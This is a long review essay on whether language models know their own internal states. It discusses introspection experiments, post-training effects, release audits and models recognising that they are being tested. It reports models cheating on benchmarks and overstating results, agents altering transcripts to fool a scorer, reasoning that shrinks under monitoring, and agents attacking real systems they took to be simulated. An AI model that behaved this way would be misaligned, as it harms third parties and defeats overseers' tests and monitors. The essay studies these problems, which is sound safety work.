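In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences, then trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. On a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when trained on shuffled labels. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can hardly know which sentence was altered. The classifier succeeds because the alteration leaves a trace that spreads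 through the later computation.

The same study followed OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, through its training. Early on, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. After pre-training and some further training, but before any post-training, the classifier's accuracy had risen only slightly, to 99.1%, while that of the model's answers had reached 89.6%. The information was available from early in training, and the model later gained the ability to use it in its answers.

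A model can use a signal in its choices without being able to report it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected Qwen2.5-32B with a vector that separates descriptions of pain from those of similar states such as sadness. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain vector and 29% with a sadness vector. A classifier could tell the two states apart almost perfectly. Yet two versions of the model, one trained not to deny having feelings, never named the pain in 2,880 trials.

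Ferrara then trained adapters to report the injected states. The reports were perfect on new tasks but mostly failed on new states. When the injected state was sadness, for example, one 7-billion-parameter model always called it pain, the nearest state in its training. Success after training is weak evidence that a model knew its state before training, because the model may have learned a label for each vector. The training also never rewarded the names of the new states, which may have taught the models to avoid those names.

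Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a classifier's success in two ways. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix, so nobody has to train a decoder, and the signal it finds is a "yes" to the question in the prompt. More importantly, changing the prompt alone was enough to bring much of that signal into the answer. This is good evidence of an ability, in the behavioural sense of self-modelling, that the plain question does not reveal, although the document's instructions on how to approach the question may have supplied part of that ability.

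This finding is weaker evidence of an internal self-model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection about unrecognised traces, and claim only that the model can report which concept they injected. They also have not tested whether altering the signal around layer 60 changes the answer, so the signal the logit lens detects may be a by-product of whatever produces the answer.

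## What post-training and release checks do to self-knowledge

Before releasing a language model, a developer filters its training data, fine-tunes it on example conversations, trains it on preferences between answers and applies reinforcement learning. The developer then runs benchmarks and has other models probe the model's behaviour in simulated situations. Some of these steps may help explain why a model denies being in a state that its layers register.

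Filtering and training shape a model's weights, so they can create self-knowledge, remove it, or stop the model from reporting it. Benchmarks and audits don't change the weights, so they can only detect self-knowledge or miss it, although developers may use the results to choose between versions or plan further training. To test whether training removed self-knowledge or only suppressed reports of it, researchers can make a small change that gives the model no new facts about itself. If accurate self-reports return, training had only suppressed them. If they don't, the knowledge may be gone, or the researchers may have tried the wrong change.

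### What data filtering can miss

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report published with the model, the training data included text written by other models, and Anthropic cleaned the data by methods such as removing duplicates and classifying documents.

If models learn about themselves mainly from outside descriptions, as Variengien argues, filtering out text about language models would leave a model less able to describe itself. But a filter can only act on what it can detect in the text, and a model can pick up traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

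Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher", GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, they used a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions.

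The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A simple case shows why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On an input $x$, this changes the teacher's output by about $J_x \Delta$, where $J_x$ describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student learns to copy that output by reducing the squared error, its first step is proportional to $J_x^\top J_x \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

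$$\Delta^\top J_x^\top J_x \Delta = \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student's first step therefore never moves it away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is about. If the student had different starting weights, its $J_x$ would be different and this guarantee would not hold.

In practice the effect is fragile. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found later in 2025 that it depends on a few tokens where teachers with different biases would have chosen differently. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

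These experiments show that traits can pass from one model to another, but they don't show that self-models can. A model's answer about its favourite animal is a self-report, but it is also the behaviour the researchers measured, so there is nothing separate to check it against. Researchers could test self-knowledge by giving the teacher random preferences like those in Plunkett and colleagues' study, passing them to the student through lists of numbers, and asking the student to describe the preferences it had acquired.

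### Learning to speak as an AI

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced where models' statements about themselves come from. The study used small models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families, whose training data is public, and covered 66 checkpoints from pre-training as well as OLMo 2's later stages.

The phrase "as an AI language model" did not occur in Pythia's pre-training data. It occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for OLMo 2's pre-training data, but roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example conversations that people chose to include for supervised fine-tuning.

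The OLMo base model could already write about chatbots. For every 100 of its texts that mentioned an AI in the third person, there were about six in which the writer spoke as an AI, mostly in stories about a chatbot. After post-training, there were 195 for every 100. Post-training therefore seems to create the habit of applying facts about AI to the system that is speaking, which self-modelling requires.

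That habit depends heavily on the format. When Šekrst asked the finished model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and waking to birdsong. Much of its trained self-description also disappeared when the prompt lacked the usual markers of whose turn it was to speak. If that self-description reflected self-knowledge, it would be more likely to carry over to a diary entry, although the model may have treated the request as fiction.

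### Preference training and injected concepts

It is harder to tell whether post-training can create access to internal states. The most detailed evidence comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues repeated Lindsey's concept injection experiment on open models at different stages of training.

The base version of Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers were no use for detecting injections. To find out which stage of training changes this, the researchers tested public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. They also trained their own versions on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how much more often each version reported an injection on trials with one than on trials without one.

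| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detections minus false positives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official version after preference training | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned version, trained further to imitate the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Fine-tuned version, after the researchers' preference training | +14.4 |
| The same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
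| The same, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Base model after preference training alone | +8.4 |

A negative score means that an injection made the model less likely to report one. Supervised fine-tuning thus did not produce the ability, even on the same preferred answers that worked in preference training. The difference lies in the comparison with a rejected answer. The method here was direct preference optimisation, which does without a separate reward model and minimises

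$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

$y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability its starting version assigned. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The ability still appeared when Macar and colleagues left out the starting version (+12.8) and when they used a different loss function that also compared the two answers (+14.3).

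The researchers removed each type of preference data in turn, and the score stayed between +8.3 and +14.2, so no particular subject matter was responsible either. The model therefore doesn't seem to have learned the skill from examples about introspection. It remains unclear why comparing answers would produce it.

The ability is also modest. The official preference-trained version both detected and named the concept on only 3.5% of injection trials at this setting. Preference training may not have created the sensitivity to injections, and might mainly teach a model when to say "no". In Rubin and colleagues' test, where a bias towards "yes" would not matter, a related model could usually locate an altered sentence before any post-training.

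### A default answer and what overrides it

In Gemma, an injection suppresses the features that promote a default "No", which fits this idea. Features are small components of the network's activity that each respond to a certain kind of content. Macar and colleagues use the term "gates" for the features that promote "No". Some of the earlier features that suppress the gates respond to a specific subject, such as geological terms when the injected concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections and changes of topic.

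The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they injected a concept but set the 200 strongest gate candidates to the values they would have had without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Changing the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" had almost no effect.

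These false reports show that the answer depends on the state of the gates, whatever caused that state. The mechanism is a more elaborate version of Singh and colleagues' threshold rule. It would not satisfy anyone who requires second-order computation, but it does more than turn one kind of activation into a "yes".

If a model reported an injection whenever the injected vector $v$ pointed far enough in a certain direction $d$, it would need

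$$v \cdot d > \theta, \quad \text{with } \theta > 0$$

Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well, and injected the difference between the two concepts, $v$, and its opposite, $-v$. For 23.3% of the pairs, both injections produced a report. A single direction with a fixed threshold cannot explain this, because if $v$ produced a report, $-v$ could not.

Naming a concept mostly uses other parts of the network. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Restoring the gates to their normal values lowered this only to 46.2%. So a model can lose most of its ability to report that it detected a thought and still be able to name the concept.

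The gate mechanism was much weaker in the base model, so post-training seems to have developed it rather than just exposed it. The mechanism also depends partly on the conversation's format. Gemma detected injections best in its usual role as an assistant. Without the usual roles, it detected fewer but still produced no false positives. When the prompt framed the exchange as a story, it began to report injections that had not happened.

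### Evidence of silencing

Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations. Macar and colleagues suspected that the same training makes models deny having thoughts. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

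Removing the direction could have made the model more sensitive to injections, or just readier to say "yes". A standard calculation helps to separate the two. Suppose that the internal signal varies from trial to trial in a bell curve, and that the model reports an injection when the signal exceeds a threshold. The model's sensitivity is then the distance between the average signals with and without an injection, measured in standard deviations:

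$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false positive rate})$$

The altered model's sensitivity is $d' = z(0.638) - z(0.073) \approx 1.8$, where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. If the original model had the same sensitivity but a stricter threshold, its detection rate of 10.8% would imply a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which is practically the same as the observed 0%. A change in threshold alone could therefore explain these figures. The share of detections in which the model also named the concept did not improve either, at 43% before the change and 38% after. On this reading, the original model already had the signal, but refusal training kept the model from reporting it.

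A second intervention supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a single bias vector, like those Wang and colleagues used to instil risk-seeking, to make the model report injections correctly. On 100 concepts not used in training, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without any false positives, and raised the rate of both detecting the injection and naming the concept by 54.7 points. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it carries no information about whether a concept was injected or which one. Macar and colleagues conclude that it mostly makes the model report more assertively what it already registers.

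Neither intervention is an easy fix for developers. Removing the refusal direction makes a model much less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Macar and colleagues note that Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training for detecting injections also weakened refusals. Safe behaviour and frank self-report may therefore conflict in current models, at least with these methods.

### Trained denials and trained affirmations

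Researchers can check a model's report of an injected concept because they know which concept they injected, but they have no known answer against which to check its claims about consciousness. The finding about injected concepts therefore doesn't show that training has suppressed a true report when a model denies having experience.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) comes close to this view. In each of 4,595 conversations, one of 115 models chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", wrote a response to it, and then described the quality of its thinking in a survey. The models explicitly denied having preferences in 11.4% of the first replies and denied having experiences in 18.0% of the surveys. Rates varied widely between models. In 84 models, the denial rate was at most 25% at both points, while the Qwen 3.5 family mostly denied both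 preferences and experiences. Kimi-K2.5's rate rose from 2.5% in the first reply to 100% in the survey, and GPT-5.1's rose from 5% to 85%.

DeTure argues that developers have trained models to misrepresent themselves, so nobody can trust the models' reports about their intentions or safety. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of models tested suggests. The study measured what models write, not how developers trained them. A model that picks a prompt shows a preference in the sense that it tends to choose that prompt, but it may be right to deny that it enjoys anything. The survey also began with an account of research on introspection, which could have encouraged models to describe experiences. The wording might therefore have lowered some models' rates of denial as much as training raised others'.

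Šekrst agrees that trained denials are poor evidence but, like Perez and Long, applies the same standard to affirmations. A statement is evidence for a state only if it is about the system that makes it and depends on the state in question. If training makes a model deny consciousness whether or not it is conscious, then

$$\frac{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{conscious})}{P(\text{denial} \mid \text{not conscious})} = 1$$

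and the denial should not change anyone's mind. The same ratio applies to a trained affirmation. It follows that discrediting a denial does not make its opposite more likely.

The small OLMo 2 assistant's answers about whether it was conscious depended largely on the wording of the question. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Training doesn't appear to have suppressed this second answer, since the same instruction had produced only three such claims after supervised fine-tuning alone. Asking for one word without hedging produced nine. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Larger ones may answer more consistently, but that consistency could also come from more thorough training.

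A statement that training has shaped can still be evidence of a model's internal state. A manufacturer decides what a thermometer displays, but the reading is evidence because it changes with the temperature. Šekrst allows that a trained policy could in principle depend on an internal state in the same way. The preference-trained OLMo-3.1 is arguably an example, since its reports of injections resulted from training but still varied with the injections.

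Nobody knows how to switch consciousness on and off in a model, so researchers cannot compare a model with and without it. Removing safety training is no substitute. A 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, which Šekrst discusses, found that safety training makes models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. Undoing that training may therefore change how readily a model attributes minds in general, without improving its access to its own.

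### What release checks ask about the model

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the result, so it doesn't train a model to describe accurately how it got there unless the developer also grades the description. Zeng and colleagues rewarded accurate self-prediction during training, but this produced only small gains.

Anthropic looks for one kind of false self-report during training. An automated classifier flags episodes in which the model's final account of its work contradicts what it did. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6. The true rates are probably higher, since the classifier flags only clear-cut cases. The test compares the model's account with its actual behaviour, but the record of the task contains everything the model needs to pass, so an accurate account may only show that the model reread the record.

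Ordinary benchmarks mostly test knowledge of the world. Even when a model may decline to answer, its total score can hide how well it can tell which questions it can answer correctly. If the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, a model that answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right scores 20. A model that answers only 20 questions, all correctly, also scores 20, but it is much better at recognising which of its answers are reliable. Anthropic reports nearly the same net score for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, although Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions and gave more right and more wrong answers.

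Automated behaviour audits cover far more situations. Anthropic released two open-source tools for them in 2025, Petri and Bloom. In Petri, one model plays the users and simulates the tools in a scenario the researcher describes, and another judges the tested model's behaviour. Bloom generates many scenarios to measure how often a single behaviour, such as flattery, occurs. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, and a judge model scored each session on several dozen qualities.

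One of these qualities is how well the model's actions match its descriptions of itself, particularly in ethical decisions. This is the closest the audit comes to testing self-modelling, but it is much looser than the self-prediction tests because a judge gives an overall score instead of comparing a prediction with a measured rate. If the description comes first, the model can also read it and act to match. Binder and colleagues avoided this by asking for the prediction and the behaviour in separate conversations.

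Audits can also miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one session out of 10,000, the chance that it never appears in 4,100 sessions is $(1 - 0.0001)^{4100} \approx 66\%$. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations. An accurate self-report of rare behaviour would be especially valuable, but the developer could hardly check it.

Common habits would be easier to use. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some computer tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords. In a later test with a login screen and no password, every released Claude model tried to obtain login details on every task. An evaluator could ask a model in advance what it would do at such a screen. The correct answer is known, the habit came from unintended training, and a model that described only what a good assistant should do would get it wrong.

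The system card also includes interviews about the model's circumstances. Mythos 5.1 rated its own sentiment consistently across interviews, but a fixed persona would produce the same consistency. Its most frequent concern was the validity of its own self-reports, and it often remarked that it might answer positively only because of its training. This doubt is reasonable, but the model could have learned it from public discussion of the problem. Šekrst points out that hedging may also be a product of training, since Anthropic asks Claude in its published principles to remain uncertain about whether it is conscious.

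Claude Opus 5's estimate of the chance that its welfare matters morally also changed with what it had read. The blog post *Claude Opus 5* reports an estimate of 41%, and of 15–35% after the model had seen material such as a draft of its system card and internal documents. The model may have updated sensibly on new evidence, but either way, its estimate seems to be based more on an argument about systems like itself than on observing its own state.

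A test called "self-recognition bias" can measure something other than self-knowledge. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Because the model was told who the author was, it did not have to recognise the authorship itself. The Mythos 5.1 card has no section on predicting the model's own behaviour or detecting injected concepts. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicates that the next card, released in November for Fable 5.2, again covers a behaviour audit, self-serving bias, honesty and automated interviews.

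A model could therefore be able to predict which questions it will get wrong, or detect changes to its own activations, and score no better on most of these checks than a model that behaves the same way but lacks these abilities. It could even score worse on one measure. If a model claims that it would do something harmful in a situation other than the one being tested, the audit counts this as indirect evidence of misalignment. This is sensible for a safety audit, because such a claim is a warning, but if two models would behave equally badly, the one that correctly predicts its behaviour gets the worse score. A developer who selected or trained models on that score would favour models that don't disclose the harmful things they would do.

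## When the model recognises that it is being tested

Developers check models in simulated situations before release. The results apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is a kind of self-knowledge because it concerns the model's own circumstances. The Situational Awareness Dataset included questions about it.

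A model that recognises that it is being tested may change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Other kinds of self-knowledge mostly don't change the behaviour being tested. For example, a model that correctly predicts it will miscount the letters in a word will make the same mistake in a separate run.

This also affects tests of self-prediction, because they use measured behaviour as the ground truth. Suppose a model gives way to 30% of objections in ordinary use, but to only 10% in tests it recognises. If it predicts 30%, it is right about ordinary use, but the evaluator will mark it wrong.

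### Recognising a test and saying so

Researchers have to measure recognition, statements and changes in behaviour separately, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention a test without behaving any differently. An early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025), reported that language models can recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models registered internally with what they wrote.

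They used 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations gave a direction for each layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_i^{\text{user}} - a_i^{\text{evaluator}}\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the vector at the last token of a prompt. The researchers then measured how far the activations for new prompts pointed in this direction, using 100 real user messages and 100 questions from MASK, a test of honesty. At each model's best layer, the score put a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, it did worse than chance.

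The two sets of prompts also differ in topic and style. A model can represent that a message reads like an exam question without representing that it is being tested. A random direction did not separate the prompts in the same way, but the direction that did could still be tracking style. A stricter comparison would use test questions and user messages on the same subjects and in the same style.

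Heidari and colleagues had each model answer 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and another model judged whether the answers showed any awareness of a test. For every model, at least 93.9% of answers showed none. The internal score correlated only weakly with the judge's score, below 0.19 at every layer, and for most models a random direction predicted the judge's score just as well. But every prompt in this comparison came from the same test, and very few answers mentioned being tested, so a strong correlation would have been hard to find.

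Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side raised the judge's scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This may be the same effect that Lindsey saw when a strong injection of "vegetables" made a model write about vegetables. The direction came from prompts that mentioned an evaluator, so adding it could make a model talk about evaluators regardless of what it had concluded about its situation.

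Post-training seems to make models better at recognising tests and more likely to say so. The Olmo base models already separated test questions from user messages to some extent, and did so more clearly after supervised fine-tuning. In the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with any sign of test awareness rose from 0.9% in the base version to 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

### Measurements in the newest models

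Developers usually measure stated awareness by having another model search the tested model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two sets of such results, one from past coding tasks that OpenAI reconstructed and the other from deception and sabotage tests run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

For recent Claude models, Anthropic also looks at activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading activations examines each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect recognition of a test to a particular choice the model made.

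| Model | Test | Evidence of awareness | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reconstructed coding tasks | Reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reconstructed coding tasks | Reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests | Reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests | Reasoning | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audit | Activations | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's audit | Activations | 35% |
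| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audit | Activations | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audit | Activations | 43% |

Within each kind of test, newer models show apparent awareness of being tested more often, but rates from different tests are not comparable. Astra's rate in Apollo's tests rose to 50.6% when it used the most reasoning. In the original coding traffic, which was not simulated, 0.76% of records still showed apparent awareness of a test. Several models produced that traffic, so Astra's higher rate of 9.6% in the simulation may reflect flaws in the simulation, or Astra may just mention tests more readily.

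cheema objects that Anthropic's 43% says nothing about the direction or size of the effect. A model that recognises a test might refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise have accepted, or it might take a risk because it expects no real consequences. Both would count towards the 43%, and so might a choice that hardly mattered.

Models can also mention tests less often while still recognising them. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor, although further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic later found significantly more stated awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. A developer who looked only at the models' reasoning might conclude that recognition had declined and then returned.

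Reasoning may become a poorer source of evidence as models gain more control over it. OpenAI found that Astra could control the content of its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. In one evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make that reasoning much shorter.

### Changing what the model believes

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, weakening its internal representation of the test should make it behave worse. When Anthropic weakened that representation in Claude Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even after the intervention, the model behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without one.

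Such an intervention may make the model less suspicious in general, as well as less likely to believe it is being tested, because recognising a test and recognising a harmful request may both involve suspicion. A less suspicious model would cooperate more with misuse even if its good behaviour had never depended on believing it was observed. To separate these explanations, researchers could weaken a representation of suspicion unrelated to tests and see whether the model changes in the same way.

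Another approach is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a planted opportunity to cheat and added one line to the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Since both models had the same information, the difference lay in how they used it.

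The results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them tentative. The added line may also have prompted the model to behave well, since it mentions that the benchmark measures behaviour. Describing the task as a benchmark of programming speed instead would help to separate this effect from that of recognising a test.

The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of planted opportunities to cheat, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task with no planted trap, and peralice has the impression that it lies and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5. Its low cheating rate on the benchmark may therefore partly reflect an ability to spot traps.

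### Why a clean result is ambiguous

Let $p$ be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test. Let $m_1$ be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and $m_0$ its rate in the others. The test measures only the combined rate:

$$r = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

A low $r$ is good news if both rates are low. But $r$ will also be low if the model usually recognises the test and behaves well when it does. The behaviour in the test is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether the model has a good disposition or only behaves well when it recognises the test.

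In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Suppose that Astra never falsifies labels when it recognises a test. Its rate in the remaining runs would then be

$$m_0 = \frac{0.17\%}{1-p}$$

$m_0$ would be only 0.34% if the model recognised half of the tests, but 17% if it recognised 99% of them. Stated awareness gives only a rough idea of $p$, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given so much stated awareness and only three days of testing.

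One remedy is to leave out the runs in which the model mentions a test, as OpenAI did with its reconstructed coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when neither model had shown signs of awareness of being tested. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still could.

The same ambiguity affects tests of ability, since a model that recognised one could deliberately perform below its true level.

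### When the belief is wrong

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may treat its actions as harmless if it takes its surroundings to be unreal. In that case $m_1$ is higher than $m_0$, and the test overstates the danger in ordinary use. That is reassuring only if the model can tell a test from reality, and several accidents in 2026 showed that models sometimes cannot.

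*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude had to break into a fictional target during an exercise. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

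Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. The stated belief did not fit the evidence well. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% of the results as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

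The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original model could ignore. Still, the model evidently could recognise real systems but did not use that ability. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, a tool that translates its activations into text described something as real, although such tools can produce false details.

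Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, adding signs of a real system made it more likely to say that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. The share of runs in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

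Stated beliefs about whether the environment was real hardly affected the first model's actions, but they had a large effect on a second model, which Anthropic used only for research. This model had broken into another organisation's system and stopped after recognising a real company's name. Anthropic replayed that moment with different openings to the model's reasoning. The model stopped in every run when the opening said the environment was real, in 14% of runs when the opening was neutral, and in none when it said the environment was simulated.

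A model's behaviour sometimes depends more on whether it thinks it has permission than on whether it thinks it is in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that it was attacking a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, whereas a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%. An evaluator who asked only whether the model thought it was in a simulation would have missed its mistake about consent.

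Anthropic suggests that training may encourage a model to assume wrongly that it is in a simulation when it is unsure, because many training tasks do take place in simulations.

A model can also be right that it is in a test but wrong about how the test works. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they studied ways to alter the transcripts. This false belief drove much of what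 the agents did, but a yes-or-no measure of evaluation awareness would not detect it.

### Making the results more informative

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Some of the clues were hard to avoid, such as messages from supposed people that read as if a language model had written them.

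The UK's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty when it tested Astra in a similar simulation. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. It also noticed some real errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as fake, these runs are weak evidence about what it would do to real ones. But the Mythos 5 incident shows that a model can call its environment fake when it isn't, so the institute could not dismiss the attacks.

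Developers can avoid some of the artificial clues by building tests from real use. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model write a replacement. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. To check the realism, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol pick the real record from pairs of original and simulated ones. It chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra is more capable, however, and may detect clues that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

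This method also cannot show what situations the new model would have got itself into, because other models wrote the earlier turns. Old conversations become less representative as people change how they use the system, which OpenAI noted when it tried the method on GPT-5.4. Serious misbehaviour is also rare in such data (Astra's 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags), so the test is of little use for studying situations that staff seldom create.

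Evaluators can also compare a model's test results with its behaviour after release. If a model breaks rules in 1% of tests but 5% of similar real tasks, the tests underestimated how often it breaks rules, whether or not it ever mentioned being tested. OpenAI now monitors all the work Astra does with tools, which makes such comparisons possible. However, they come too late to inform the decision to release the model, and they depend on matching the real tasks to the tests.

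They also depend on a monitor that does not rely solely on the model's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the record of the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Before release, a developer could use measurements inside the model to estimate how often it recognises a test without saying so, then strengthen or weaken that recognition and report how much each kind of behaviour changes. Recognition would do little harm to the results if the model behaved the same way whether or not it believed it was being tested, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. But a finding that nothing changed would be convincing only if the developer had altered the representation the model actually uses to recognise tests.

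## What measurements inside the model add

Researchers can measure a model's activations to detect information that the model represents but that does not appear in its output. They can also change the activations to find out which internal states an answer depends on. Both methods require them to identify the relevant state among thousands of numbers per token and then check that they identified it correctly.

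### Finding the words a model is ready to say

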